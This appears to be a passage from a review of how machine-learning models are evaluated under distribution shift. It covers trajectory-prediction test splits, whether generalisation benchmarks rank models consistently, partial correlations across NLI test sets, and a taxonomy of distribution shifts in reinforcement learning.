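- **Environments** turns each road map into a graph and sorts the graphs into ten clusters by shape. It holds out the clusters that are most compact and best separated from the rest.

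The held-out maps in Environments are mostly straight roads with few crossings, so this test set is unfamiliar but arguably simpler than the training data. The three test sets overlap little. For any two of them, shared scenarios make up 1% to 9% of all the scenarios in either.

Navarro and colleagues trained four transformers, with 1.5 to 27.2 million parameters, and a simple baseline called Naive that receives only the car's own past movement. Each model predicts six possible paths. BrierFDE measures how far the best path's end point is from the true end point and adds a penalty if the model gave that path a low probability. The miss rate is the share of scenarios in which no path comes close enough to the truth. The collision rate is the share in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. The table shows the average change from validation to test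 data across the five models.

| Split | BrierFDE | Miss rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.4% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +19.6% | +26.3% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +9.3% | +2.0% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +11.3% | +8.5% | −5.4% |

BackgroundAgents is the hardest split and EgoSafeShift the easiest of the deliberate splits when ranked by BrierFDE. Ranking by collision rate reverses the order. Collisions fell under BackgroundAgents, probably because deleting the background road users leaves fewer others to hit rather than because the models became safer. One model, AutoBot, still had a 12% rise in its collision rate.

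To summarise the results, Navarro and colleagues define two scores, quality and stability, which compare a model's errors with those of a reference. For one metric on one benchmark, the score is

√[(reference error on validation data / model error on validation data) × (reference error on test data / model error on test data)]

A value above 1 means the model does better than the reference. The reference for quality is the Naive baseline on the same split, and the reference for stability is the same kind of model trained and tested on the random split. Each score is averaged over five metrics and then over the three benchmarks.

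For example, Wayformer's BrierFDE under BackgroundAgents was 2.901 on validation data and 3.486 on test data, against 12.019 and 13.395 for Naive. Naive's errors were 4.14 and 3.84 times as large, and the geometric mean of these ratios, √(4.14 × 3.84) = 3.99, is Wayformer's quality on this metric. The same calculation for collisions gives 0.66, so Wayformer did worse there than Naive, which receives no information about other road users. The average over the five metrics is still 3.10, which obscures the poor collision result, because the other four metrics all measure distance from the true path.

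| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly opposite, with eight of the ten pairs of models ordered differently. Naive is the most stable model but the least accurate, and AutoBot has the lowest collision rates despite being the least stable. A study that reported only the relative drop in performance would therefore make a poor model look best.

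Naive's high stability, which comes from its score of 1.19 on Environments, also shows a weakness in the stability score. Naive's BrierFDE on Environments was 8.4 on validation data and 8.1 on test data, compared with 11.2 and 11.4 under the random split. Both splits use the same corpus, so re-splitting can't make all the scenarios easier at once. The version of Naive trained for Environments was probably just better, either because its training roads were more varied or by chance. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so we can't tell which. Several training runs per split would show how much of each stability score is due to chance.

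### Whether results on one test predict results on another

If tests with the same purpose ranked models in the same order, a researcher would need to run only one. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) checked whether tests of compositional generalisation do. It ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits of the data sets SCAN, GeoQuery, Spider and COGS, which pairs generated English sentences with formal representations of their meaning. The models were the pretrained T5 and BART, three networks trained from scratch, and one system designed for compositional tasks.

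They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the property τ). For every pair of models, one checks whether both splits put the same model ahead:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The average over all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22. Six models form 15 pairs, so this average corresponds to about nine pairs of models being ranked in the same order on both splits, compared with seven or eight by chance. The rankings varied even when the researchers retrained the models with different random seeds and tested them on the same split, with an average τ of 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits had a τ above 0.7, the threshold for high agreement.

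Agreement between model rankings depended on the source of the data, averaging 0.54 between splits of human-written data, 0.22 between splits of generated data, and 0.19 between the two kinds. Sun and colleagues also found that sharing a data source predicted similar rankings better than sharing an interpretation of compositionality. The best model can therefore still differ between two studies with the same type of property and rule if their base distributions differ.

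Some of the disagreement probably comes from splits that nearly every model fails. On SCAN's jump split, T5 scored 95.0% and the other five models scored between 0% and 0.4%. Ten of the 15 pairwise comparisons on that split are therefore between two failing models, whose order means very little. Many of the highest agreements were between a compositional split and a random one. This suggests that splits can agree because some models are better in general, rather than because both splits measure the same compositional skill.

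Where accuracy on the line holds, scores on two shifted test sets may rise together simply because the model is improving. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this effect by calculating partial correlations, which measure whether two scores still move together after controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

The method has three steps:

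1. Finetune one model and, at several checkpoints, measure its accuracy on in-distribution data and on each shifted test set.
2. For each shifted test set, fit a curve that predicts accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy to get a residual.
3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for each pair of test sets.

In this invented example, the curve is a straight line:

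| In-distribution accuracy | Test A | Test B | Residual on A | Residual on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 50% | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 70% | 58% | 58% | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| 80% | 67% | 58% | +2.4 | −2.4 |
| 90% | 68% | 66% | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The accuracies on A and B have a correlation of 0.77, which suggests that progress on one test carries over to the other. But their partial correlation is −1, which means that whenever the model does better than expected on A, it does worse than expected on B.

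Boglioni and colleagues studied generalisation in natural language inference using two families of open language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They finetuned each model on up to 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, then tested it on the other corpus and six further test sets, including HANS.

The plain accuracies look fairly consistent, since the largest model in each family was usually the best or close to it, but every model did badly on at least one test set. After finetuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs on which guessing would give 50%.

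The partial correlations showed no stable pattern. The same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and neither training corpus gave clearly stronger ones. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that studies of generalisation need several shifted test sets.

Some of this instability may be noise. When a model is guessing, small changes in its score are uninformative. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to have similar scores, so two scores that drift independently can look strongly correlated within a training run. Using three runs per model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

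The study covers only one task, and its models are small by 2026 standards. The models may also have seen some of the test sets in pretraining, and most of the study's checks for this were inconclusive. A single test can still help in choosing between models of very different ability, because the stronger model will often do better on most tests. The finding gives more reason for caution when someone improves a model's score on one shifted test set and expects the same training to help on another.

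### When a model's actions shape its data

In the splits described so far, a rule selects examples from a distribution that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions, so its behaviour affects the data it collects. For example, a robot that usually turns left in a corridor collects mostly pictures of the rooms on the left. If it learns to turn right, it will collect different pictures even though the building is the same.

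Comparing the pictures from before and after training would show a change in p(x). Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, don't count this as a distribution shift. They define a shift by changes in the processes that generate the data. In one step, the agent is in state s, receives an observation o and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and a reward r. The joint distribution is

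p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift requires a change in at least one of five components:

| Component | Example for the robot |
|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s) at the start of an episode | It starts in a different room |
| Observation mechanism, p(o given s) | Its camera is lower |
| Policy implementation, p(a given s, o) | The same network runs with lower numerical precision |
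| Transition dynamics, p(s′ given s, a) | The floor is slippery |
| Reward mechanism, p(r given s, a, s′) | Speed earns a higher reward |

The third row excludes ordinary learning, which changes the policy but not how the agent carries it out. The fourth row includes only changes in where the same action leads.

This definition limits a shift to something an experimenter can change and report. It excludes a problem that many researchers call distribution shift, in which an agent learns from recorded data and then enters situations that the recordings barely cover. Wibowo and colleagues treat this as a lack of coverage, because the environment may not have changed. An experimenter studying this problem still has to compare the data.

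Hupkes and colleagues' definition can describe a changed environment for one fixed policy. The base distribution is then a mixture of steps from before and after the change, and τ marks whether each step came before or after. But a second agent that acts differently would produce a different base distribution. Researchers can therefore give two review classifiers the same test set, but they can only give two agents the same environment, such as the same changed building.

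The observations can also hide a shift completely. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. Two components have changed, but the agent still sees "left" in 70% of starts and can discover the change only by moving.

The timing of a shift also matters when comparing results. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes between training and deployment from changes while the agent is still learning. When the change happens during learning, there is no fixed test stage, and the result of interest includes how quickly the agent recovers. They tested three learning algorithms in a simple grid world, changing one component at episode 250 and letting training continue. They combined performance before and after the change with the speed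 and extent of recovery into a single adaptation score. None of the three algorithms was best under every change.

They found similar reversals in published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that changes what agents see. These are the success rates of two methods on tasks with a simulated robot hand, with the training figures estimated from published graphs:

| Method | Training conditions | Large change in colours | Large change in camera view |
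|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 51% |

Changing the colours alters the initial state, while changing the camera view alters the observation mechanism. If a paper tested only one of these changes, either method could appear more robust, depending on which change it tested.

However, naming the component that changed doesn't specify the size of the change. In another benchmark, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced an agent's return (its total reward) by 84% when added to its observations, but by 34% when added to its actions. Wibowo and colleagues point out that equal amounts of noise aren't necessarily equally large shifts. Even two changes to the same component can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, a mild change in the weather and new road layouts both count as shifts in the initial state between training and deployment.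 A method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training, 98 after the weather change and 3.3 on the new layouts.
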